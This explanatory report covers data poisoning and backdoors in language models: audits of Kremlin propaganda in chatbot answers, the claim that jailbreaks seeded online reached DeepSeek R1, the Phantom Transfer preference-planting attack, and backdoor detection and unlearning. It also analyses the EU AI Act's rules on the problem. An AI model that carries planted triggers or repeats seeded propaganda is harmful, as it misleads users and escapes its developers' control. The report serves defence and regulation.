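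The first widely quoted measurement came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Moscow-based network and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. The company's summary refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which means pages that a chatbot finds through live web search when someone asks a question, although many readers took the result as proof of poisoned training data. A developer can exclude a website from search results immediately, but text that a model has learned in training is much harder to remove.

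Later audits produced very different rates. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, tested four chatbots in April 2025. The Global Disinformation Index, which assesses news sites, tested two models in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, used 18,263 answers collected from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election.

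| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts, 10 of them about obscure claims | 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
| GDI | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% of 256 answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites |
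| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election, in three languages | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian |

Much of the variation comes from which questions the auditors asked and what they counted. For example, an answer that cites a Russian outlet to contradict it counts in the last row but not in the first. Chatbots do worst on subjects that almost nobody except a propaganda site has written about, known as data voids. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, all 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from prompts about obscure claims, but this is only modest evidence because 10 of the 13 prompts were about such claims. Data voids also can't explain every case, since Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network,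 and most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Exposure to hostile-state sources did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute it mainly to how the assistants select sources.

The problem may also be smaller than it first appeared. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, summarise a larger study in which leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda much less often than in earlier audits. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

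None of these rates shows what the models learned in training. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, came closer with an audit of Common Crawl. It counted 37 English-language pages from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later count equals about 0.002% of the size of a typical monthly crawl of 2 billion pages, before any developer's filters. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data only up to December 2023.

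Tests of older propaganda gave mixed results. When given the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its websites. The archived copies of pages from a pro-Chinese network were mostly empty, because their text loads only in a browser. The RT result is good evidence that the article, or copies of it, was in the training data. It does not show that an assistant built on the model would present the claim as true, and RT may have written the article purely for human readers.

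Propaganda can also reach models through more trusted websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, nearly half of them in Russian. An editor who cites an article may repeat its claims on the page, although the link alone does not bring the article's text into a dataset.

There is strong evidence that chatbots sometimes pass on Kremlin claims they find through live search, and that training archives contain propaganda. Evidence that the Pravda network has changed any model's weights is still lacking.

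### The DeepSeek R1 case

A better-known claim about training concerns R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The primary account is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post that Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) published the following month. The pseudonymous Pliny publishes jailbreaks, or prompts that get around a model's safety training, in public code repositories. The post reports that R1 dropped its restrictions in response to a prompt that referred to Pliny's work. Because this happened without live web search, *Poison in the Pipeline* concludes that DeepSeek had trained R1 on a repository containing jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

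R1 may well have learned from that repository, but the post does not establish this. It includes no examination of the training data and describes no comparison, such as trying the prompt with an invented name or on a model older than the repository. R1 could have learned about Pliny from social media. The prompt might even have worked without any knowledge of Pliny, since the security company HiddenLayer found R1 vulnerable to jailbreaks in general.

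The evidence of deliberate seeding is weaker still. The post describes a July 2024 online discussion in which a participant predicted that planted text would take about six months to affect new models, and it presents R1 as confirmation. It gives no evidence that Pliny published the jailbreaks to get them into training data. Others nevertheless repeated the claim with more certainty. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report with recommendations for the US government, states that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" and cites only this post.

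### Neither an intrusion nor an accident

Seeded content fits poorly into the AI Act's division between unintended failures and attacks. Its publisher acts deliberately, so the content is not an unintended failure, but the publisher does not break into any system because the developer's own crawler fetches the page. The Pravda network makes this easy by giving crawlers a directory of its pages.

The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. It is debatable whether this describes someone who lawfully published an article that a developer then chose to copy. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", which raises the same difficulty because the articles are public and the developer itself added them to the dataset.

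The publisher's intent is a difficult test for lawmakers to use, because it is hard to prove and often harmless. A health ministry may publish vaccine advice in the hope that chatbots will repeat it, and companies write web pages so that chatbots will recommend their products. Dataset owners who plant a secret phrase to detect unlicensed training also intend to change a model's behaviour. A ban on publishing to influence models would cover all of them, and in many countries it would conflict with freedom of expression.

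The EU blocked RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, in 2022. Most chatbots still give users access to material from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The sanctions restrict distribution within the EU, but they do not stop RT from publishing in Moscow or an American archive from copying its pages. RT published its article about biological laboratories almost a year after the block.

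In other cases, nobody has done anything wrong. Independent broadcasters have a right to block crawlers, even though doing so leaves controlled outlets with a larger share of the data. The natural Trojans that Reese and colleagues describe can fall into both legal categories, accident and attack, because a model learns the shortcut without anyone intending it and somebody can then exploit it.

A duty to examine the data would avoid these questions of motive, and the Act's article on data governance takes roughly this approach for high-risk systems. Such a duty could reasonably require a provider to know that one government supplied a tenth of its training text in a given language, but not to verify every medical claim in 2 trillion tokens.

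## What defences and tests can guarantee

A duty to examine training data is only as strong as the methods for examining it. Developers can filter the data before training, limit how much any single example influences the result, inspect the finished model, or try to remove the effect of bad data they have found. Most of the evidence for these defences comes from experiments, which show only that a defence stopped the attacks the researchers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size, including those not yet invented.

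### Filtering the data

Filters look for text that stands out. Some search for strange characters, gibberish or unusually frequent words, and others use a language model to judge each document. These filters work well against conspicuous poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught every example that an attacker had poisoned by inserting the made-up word "BadMagick".

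Triggers made of ordinary words are much harder to spot. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) describes a test of ready-made scanners on prompts for models that handle both text and images. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of the prompts in which lookalike characters replaced normal letters, but the scanners flagged almost none of the prompts that had an ordinary word inserted.

Reading a random sample of the data, as Chinese rules require, finds common problems but usually misses rare ones. The corpus in the gibberish experiment had 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

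Draganov and colleagues also built an attack whose individual examples show almost no sign of poisoning. They told one model, the teacher, to love a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it answer about 52,000 ordinary requests as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer that referred to the target or that a judge model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers looked like training data for concise replies, such as "59°" for a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Yet models fine-tuned on them picked up the teacher's preference. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites, even after the researchers had removed a random tenth of the data. Models trained on clean data almost never named the targets.

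Filters hardly helped. A judge model given a full description of the attack, including the target, caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Without that description, a judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned data, but 7.8% of the clean data. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time after the judge with the description had filtered the data, and 60% of the time after another model had paraphrased every answer.

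The paper's claim that nobody can filter out this poison is a little too strong. Paraphrasing cut the rate for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison also stopped the attack for one of the four targets, although no developer could expect to have such samples. Draganov and colleagues suspect that the preference lies in subtle patterns of wording spread across many answers. If so, checking documents one at a time will miss it.

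A contractor who supplies post-training data could carry out this attack, but a stranger posting blog comments could not, because it requires poisoning a large share of the fine-tuning dataset. In the main experiments, the whole dataset was poisoned, and in the backdoor version half of it was. Unlike in the gibberish experiment, success depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the amount. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Provenance records can therefore help where filters fail, because they at least identify who supplied the dataset.

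### Limiting each example's influence

Partition aggregation limits how many models any one training example can affect, without trying to recognise poison. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed it in *Deep Partition Aggregation* for classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list. The developer splits the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate classifier on each part, and gives every new input to all *k* classifiers. The final output is the label with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part from its own content, so adding an example cannot move any of the others.

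An inserted example therefore changes one part, one classifier and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. This gives a simple guarantee:

*r* insertions cannot change the result if votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2*r*

To withstand 250 insertions, the winner must lead by more than 500 votes. The lead can't exceed the number of models, so the developer needs more than 500 of them, each trained on less than 1/500 of the data. With only 501 models, all of them would have to vote the same way. With more models, some can vote differently, but each is trained on less data. The table applies this to a corpus of 260 billion tokens, assuming that all other votes go to a single rival.

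| Models | Votes the winner needs | Share of models that must agree | Training text per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 501 | 100% | 519 million tokens |
| 1,000 | 751 | 75.1% | 260 million tokens |
| 5,000 | 2,751 | 55.0% | 52 million tokens |

The usual rule is about 20 tokens per weight, so 519 million tokens are enough for a model with about 26 million weights. The full corpus would be enough for a model 500 times as large.

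The strength of partition voting's guarantee depends on how much data the task requires. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions, using over 1,000 classifiers, each trained on fewer than 60 digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was nine insertions, and for German traffic signs it was 20. A much stronger guarantee may not be possible. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if the conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

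Inspectors can use the guarantee without knowing whether the original data was clean. If the winner leads by more than 500 votes, removing up to 250 examples would not change the result either, so any 250 poisoned examples already in the data made no difference to that prediction. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. The guarantee doesn't mean that the prediction is correct, because consistent labelling mistakes could cause the same error in all 501 models.

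### From a label to a paragraph

Majority voting does not carry over directly to language models. A classifier gives one answer from a short list, whereas a language model picks one token after another from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and each choice depends on those before it. If poison changes the third token, the models are then voting on the fourth token of a different text, so a developer can't certify each token separately and assume that the whole answer is guaranteed. Voting on whole answers does not work well either, because hundreds of models will rarely write the same paragraph.

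Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, offer two ways around this. The first is for the models to vote either on each token in turn, which is slow because they must wait for each result before continuing, or on short phrases. The second is to give a weaker guarantee, which rules out a particular harmful output (they call this validity) rather than any change to the text (stability). For example, a recipe for a cleaning product may begin with "You" or "To", as long as it never recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

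In their largest test, an agent had to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a small language model, 100 each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. Together, the copies chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by splitting the examples. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

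The figure of 249 is not comparable to the 250 documents that made models write gibberish, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be present in every copy, and they could all vote for the output it triggers.

Guarantees of stability also cover very little text. Ghitu and Wicker trained groups of 20 models on human preference data. When they allowed for nine changed examples, the best voting method guaranteed only about one stable token on average. Voting worked much better in practice. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data, far more than any of the certificates allowed for, voting still reduced the attack's success in every test, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%.

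### Why capability tests miss backdoors

A company that buys a finished model usually has no training data to filter or divide, so it has to test the model itself. Ordinary capability tests could not distinguish the agents poisoned during pretraining from clean ones, because an attacker chooses a trigger that the test questions will not contain.

Asking more questions of the same kind does not help, and trying every possible trigger is impractical. Even if an inspector knew that the trigger was exactly three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 50,000³, or 125 trillion, candidates, which would take about four years to test at a million a second. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on triggers that are not a single string, such as several short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker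 can also require two triggers at once, for example signs of an American codebase together with a company name that the developer's own tests are unlikely to include.

### Inspecting the finished model

Specialised inspections look for traces of a backdoor instead of waiting for it to activate. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, began in 2020 and concentrated on models whose training data the inspector had never seen. Reese and colleagues describe two main methods in their final report, published in early 2026.

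**Weight analysis** looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is quick and needs no test inputs, but it works best on small models when the inspector has a collection of clean and poisoned ones to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint for this method to detect.

**Trigger inversion** searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, but it takes far more computing power, and large language models accept too many inputs to search them all.

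Natural Trojans, the shortcuts that models learn without anyone planting them, caused false alarms throughout the programme. The detectors also tended to adapt to the models they were developed on. Reese and colleagues found the detectors extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate.

One of the programme's experiments suggests that detectors with good scores may do worse when triggers are less reliable. In a round with large language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. This second test had only 12 such models, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable triggers made little difference to most detectors. Still,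 an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. The file-path backdoor described earlier worked on only about half of single attempts, which would put it among the less reliable ones.

A newer scanner from Microsoft looks for triggers by extracting poisoned training examples that a model has memorised. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a strong result for models of up to 14 billion weights, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in 18. The scanner also depends on memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried it on their own backdoored model and found only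 weak signs that the model had memorised the poison (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with one they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a broader set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models differ. In one test, where the trigger was a user expressing obsessive love of Harry Potter, related prompts rose towards the top of the list.

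The method gives an auditor a list of suspicious topics but does not establish whether the model has a backdoor. The auditor needs access to the model's internals, a trustworthy model for comparison and test prompts that come reasonably close to the trigger. If the trigger is a meaningless string, there may be few such prompts.

Questioning the model takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models about their preferences and had another model judge whether something was wrong. The judge flagged a problem in every test of the simple version of the attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. It did much worse on the version with a backdoor.

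Backdoors are far easier to detect once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched language after a known trigger. Some of their internal features separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly. But some of those features did not control the language switch, so turning them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

### Removing the effect of bad data

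The obvious remedy for poisoned data is to delete it and retrain the model, but *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Machine unlearning is meant to be cheaper. It adjusts the existing model's weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the deleted examples.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models against several kinds of poisoning. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a real developer would rarely have, yet no method removed the effects of every kind. *MUBox* (2025) likewise reports that success varies considerably with the type of attack, so a method's success against one backdoor is weak evidence that it will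 work against another.

One common method, gradient ascent, can give a false impression of success. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier put every article under "Sports". Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make "Sports" less likely when the trigger is present. Because the probabilities of all categories add up to 100%, the others become more likely, and the trigger may now send every article to "Business". A test that counts only articles wrongly labelled "Sports" would not detect this. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. This reduces the shift to other wrong answers, but the developer must first know or reconstruct the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee deletion.

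Retraining is no guarantee either if some of the poison remains. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining was not enough to undo the damage. This makes sense if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. A developer who removed 80% of 1,250 poisoned documents would leave 250, which was enough to poison a model in the gibberish experiment.

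One unlearning method removed a simple backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on that method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes how they can tamper with the list of examples to forget and plant a trigger that brings the forgotten material back.

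Reese and colleagues, writing after nearly all of this research, still call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved scientific problem. Training on clean data aimed at the planted behaviour can suppress a backdoor, as the language-switching experiments showed, but the developer has to know what that behaviour is.

### Robustness to altered inputs

Defences against altered inputs also differ in whether they only work in tests or can be proven to work. In adversarial training, developers train the model to correctly handle slightly altered inputs that fool it. This makes the model more resistant to similar attacks, but different ones may still succeed. In randomised smoothing, developers add random noise to many copies of an input and combine the model's answers, which can yield a proof that small changes to the input will not alter the result.

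Such proofs cover only very small changes. Levine and Feizi's earlier certificate for ordinary photographs covered changes to 16 of the tens of thousands of pixels in the median image, up from one pixel with the previous method. It is even less clear what counts as a small change to a text, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The August 2026 survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* still describes adversarial training and smoothing as the established defences, but models that process images as well as text give attackers more ways in. Imperceptible changes to images have bypassed models' safety filters and made agents leak conversations. Text and images that are harmless separately can also cause harmful behaviour when combined. Defenders can no longer assume they know which input an attacker will alter. In 2026, a provider can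 measure robustness against specified attacks and sometimes prove it for small, precisely defined changes, but cannot establish it for altered inputs in general.

### What a regulator could reasonably demand

No one can yet prove that a large language model is free of backdoors, or that unlearning has completely removed one. Regulators can still reasonably demand several things that an inspector could check.

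A provider could plant known test poison in a copy of its training data and report what share its filters caught and how much clean data they rejected. The test poison should include subtle examples, because a filter that catches every instance of "BadMagick" may miss nearly everything in a Phantom Transfer dataset. Outsiders should design at least some of the test poison. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises led by the US government in which private security companies try to poison leading models. The results would apply only to the attacks tried, but they would give an inspector something more definite to check than the word "appropriate".

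Regulators could require a backdoor scan before a model goes into critical use, along with the scanner's record of misses and false alarms on models of similar size. The scanner's designers should never have seen the models used to compile that record. Regulators could follow TrojAI, in which teams submitted software that evaluators ran on hidden models. The tests should also include triggers that don't always work. Because a scan may require access to the model's internals, a company that rents a model over the internet would have to rely on the provider or an independent auditor to run it.

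A developer whose classifier needs little training data could certify how many inserted training examples a given share of its predictions would withstand, and report how much accuracy the defence loses. For general-purpose models, partition voting takes far too much computation to use in pretraining, and the newer certificates for text cover only later stages.

After finding that a model was poisoned, its provider should show that the trigger no longer changes the model's answers at all, not just that it no longer produces the original wrong answer. The provider should also keep its training data and earlier versions of the model, because it needs them to retrain or to return to a version from before the poisoning.

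Checking an agent's commands before they run can block a harmful one even if every earlier defence has failed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such monitoring, among other defences, because we may never be certain of a model's integrity. They consider all of these defences underdeveloped, so a regulator would need to revise the required tests as new attacks appear.

The demands on each company should also depend on what it controls. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes another company's model can't filter the pretraining data, so only the original developer can answer for pretraining. The supplier can examine its own few thousand examples, scan the weights if it has them, and restrict what the finished system is allowed to do.

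## What the EU AI Act requires and leaves undefined

The AI Act's most detailed rules on data and robustness apply to finished high-risk systems. Article 10 covers the data used to develop them, and Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Poisoned pretraining data, however, enters such a system through its general-purpose model, which often comes from a different company. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones.

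A hypothetical hiring tool shows how these articles fit together. A software company takes another developer's general-purpose model, fine-tunes it on a few thousand past hiring decisions, and sells the result to employers, who use it to rank job applicants by their CVs. Before the developer collected its pretraining data, a private training academy had published thousands of web pages meant to make models favour its graduates. The model may now prefer these graduates all the time, or only when a CV contains a phrase that the academy tells them to include. That phrase would then be the trigger of a backdoor. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a hiring tool. Researchers have planted both brand preferences and backdoors in small models, but post-training removed most of the preferences.

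The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the software company has to meet Articles 10 and 15. According to the Commission, fine-tuning would make the company the provider of the underlying model as well only in exceptional cases. Otherwise, the model's developer remains responsible for it, but has far fewer duties than the software company. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) counts 23 duties in the Act that concern safety, cybersecurity or robustness. Of these, 15 fall on providers of high-risk systems and 4 on providers of general-purpose models.

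### Data governance under Article 10

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and testing data. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, lists what this must cover, including where the data came from, how the provider collected, labelled and cleaned them, and what gaps they have. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people it will affect and, "to the best extent possible", be complete and free of errors.

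The article does not mention poisoning. Some poisoned examples, such as a CV with a deliberately false label, would count as errors. But the academy's web pages might contain only true stories about successful graduates. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, the poisoned examples were correct answers to ordinary requests, so a dataset full of them could pass a check for errors. The duty to look for bias may not help either, because favouring one academy's graduates is not in itself illegal discrimination. It could be if, for example, nearly all of those graduates were men.

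The Act also leaves unclear whether Article 10 covers the pretraining data. The article clearly covers the hiring decisions that the software company used for fine-tuning. If the company had only written prompts for the model, it could cite paragraph 6, which applies the requirements only to the testing data of systems developed without training an AI model. An authority could reply that somebody did train the model, so its pretraining corpus is part of the system's training data. On the company's reading, Article 10 doesn't require anyone to examine the academy's pages, and so leaves out an established failure. The authority's reading would make a small software company answer for hundreds of millions of documents it has never seen, which it cannot do.

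### Accidents and attacks under Article 15

Article 15 of the Act, adopted in 2024, covers poisoning. As the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows, paragraph 5 names both data poisoning and model poisoning, its term for tampering with pre-trained components used in training. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. For the software company, the developer's model is a pre-trained component, so the company can't assume that the model is free of poisoning. The drafters left open how much a provider has to do about these attacks.

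Which paragraph applies depends partly on whether anyone meant harm, because paragraph 4, on robustness, covers accidental causes and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attacks. Nolte and colleagues trace this division to the Commission's first draft of the Act in 2021. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds treated resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness", and one of the Act's recitals (the non-binding explanations at its start) still does.

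The division also conflicts with older EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cyberthreats to include accidents as well as attacks. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. This suggests that the broader definition applies, but the wording of Article 15 suggests the narrower one.

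A provider may not know which category applies. If the hiring tool starts to favour the academy's graduates, the cause may be the planted pages, enthusiastic posts by real graduates, or a few employers in the fine-tuning data who happened to like the academy. All three could produce the same rankings, so the provider would have to establish someone's intentions before it knew which paragraph it had breached.

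### How resilient a system must be

The Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the first duty is stricter. They suggest lawmakers may have reasoned that errors and faults are mostly within the provider's control, while attackers' actions are not.

This reasoning works poorly for data. A developer chooses which websites to copy and which contractors to hire, so it has considerable control over its exposure to poisoning. It cannot control a recession that changes what applicants write in their CVs, although that would count as an unintended cause. The difference in wording may also matter less than it seems, because other provisions soften both standards. Providers must take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and they may leave acceptable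 risks in place. Nolte and colleagues add that risk management under the Act is continuous, so the required level changes as the research does. A provider that could reasonably skip a backdoor scan in 2024, when few scanners worked on language models, might not be able to justify skipping it once better scanners are available. The Act can therefore keep up with research to some extent without amendment, but someone still has to decide when a method has become the state of the art.

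Another difference, which matters more for poisoning, is that paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures", whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Some of the best protection against poisoned data is organisational, such as vetting contractors and recording who supplied each dataset. Nolte and colleagues leave open whether paragraph 5 implicitly includes such measures. Other articles partly fill the gap. Article 10 covers the origin of data, and Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues read Article 17, on quality management, as including a duty to secure the supply chain.

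Paragraph 5 also requires measures against "model flaws", a term that the Act does not define and that has no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues propose reading it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. They suggest counting a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced by fixed rules that people wrote. The hiring tool's preference for the academy would disappear, but a stolen password would still let someone edit the rankings. On this reading, natural Trojans could also count as model flaws.

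### Whole systems and consistent performance

Article 15 applies to AI systems, but most research on robustness tests models. A system also includes everything around the model, such as the software that prepares its inputs and checks its outputs. Suppose that the academy's phrase makes the poisoned model promote an applicant half the time, and that the hiring tool first converts each CV into a standard form, which removes the phrase from 90% of them. If the two steps are independent:

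chance that the phrase works = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5%

A test of the model alone would give 50%, ten times as high. But if the company used the same poisoned model to convert the CVs, the model might preserve the phrase, and the second step would protect much less than the calculation suggests.

The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the draft law, interprets the cybersecurity requirement as applying to the system as a whole. Nolte and colleagues agree that overall performance matters, but argue that providers must first assess each component separately and then combine the results. For the hiring tool, this would mean testing the developer's model as well as the finished product. This approach is better for poisoning because good results for the whole system could depend on a conversion step that the company later removes. But no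 agreed method exists for combining the results when components affect one another.

High-risk systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", and the Act defines neither word. One natural measure of consistency, Nolte and colleagues suggest, is variance, the average squared distance of a series of results from their mean. Suppose that one hiring tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants every month, while another alternates between 88% and 92%:

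variance of the first tool = 0

variance of the second tool = ((88 − 90)² + (92 − 90)²) ÷ 2 = 4

The first tool is more consistent, but the second does better every month, so a limit on variance would need to come with a minimum level of performance. The acceptable values would depend on the use. Some variation is unavoidable because the starting weights and the sample of data differ between training runs. Even if a tool met both requirements, a backdoor would leave its monthly figures unchanged until applicants started using the trigger phrase.

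"Lifecycle" could mean only the years when a system is in use, or everything from design to retirement. Under the broader meaning, the requirement would cover the choice of a base model. The Act adds to the ambiguity by using "lifetime" elsewhere, possibly as a synonym.

Article 15 also explicitly requires providers to address feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, in systems that keep learning after release. If employers hire the graduates that the tool recommends, and the company then adds those decisions to its training data, the academy's advantage will grow without any further poisoning. A system that doesn't keep learning can have a similar problem, because its recommendations may change who applies. Nolte and colleagues think the general accuracy requirement may cover such cases.

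### Robustness of what, and to what?

Tamponi and colleagues offer a way to define "appropriate" so that a provider can test it. They first ask which aspect of performance should remain stable. For a children's video filter, keeping out harmful videos matters more than letting through every harmless one. A shop may accept false alarms in order to miss fewer thieves. A hiring tool can reject qualified applicants or waste interviews on unqualified ones, and it may do so more often for some groups. Its provider has to decide which of these errors matters most.

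The second question is which changes the system must withstand. In text, researchers can alter characters, words or whole sentences. Applicants make typing errors, use different titles for the same job and write in different styles. Tamponi and colleagues want the changes a provider tests to depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A requirement that answers both questions might be that the share of qualified applicants on the shortlist must not fall by more than two percentage points when their CVs contain typing errors. The Act sets no such limit, and the two points are only an illustration, but an inspector could check a requirement in this form.

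This approach has a serious limitation when the training data is poisoned. Tamponi and colleagues assume that the provider starts with a fully trained and tested system, then measures how much worse it gets when the inputs change. Poisoned pretraining data can lower the starting point itself. Suppose that an unpoisoned tool would choose the better of two applicants 95% of the time when one of them attended the academy. The poisoned tool does so only 85% of the time, whether or not the CVs contain typing errors:

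loss of performance = 85% − 85% = 0

By this measure, the tool is perfectly robust to typing errors, even though the poisoning has lowered its performance by ten percentage points. The software company can't detect that loss directly because it has no unpoisoned model for comparison.

The company could still discover the general preference for the academy by taking real CVs, changing only the name of the school, and checking whether the rankings change. This test does not require access to the model's weights or pretraining data, but the company would have to include the academy among the names it tried. If the preference depends on a secret phrase, the test will probably find nothing.

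### What the developer must disclose

The software company can't inspect the pretraining data, so it depends on what the developer discloses. The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires developers of general-purpose models to give different information to three groups.

| Recipient | What the developer must provide | Likely value in the academy case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation | Could show whether the developer screened its data sources |
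| Companies that build on the model | Information about its capabilities and limitations | Could describe the data in general terms |
| The public | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content | Unlikely to mention the academy's pages |

Authorities can get the most useful information, but they have to ask for it. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues note that the documentation must describe how the developer checked for unsuitable data sources. Neither the software company nor a rejected applicant has a right to see this documentation.

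The developer must give the software company the information it needs to comply with its own obligations under the Act. Since Article 15 makes the company responsible for pre-trained components, it has a reasonable argument for receiving details about poisoning. In the Act as adopted, the information must include the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated them. But the developer may withhold trade secrets, and it could meet this requirement in general terms, for example by stating accurately that it used filtered web pages from Common Crawl. That would not help the company find the academy's pages.

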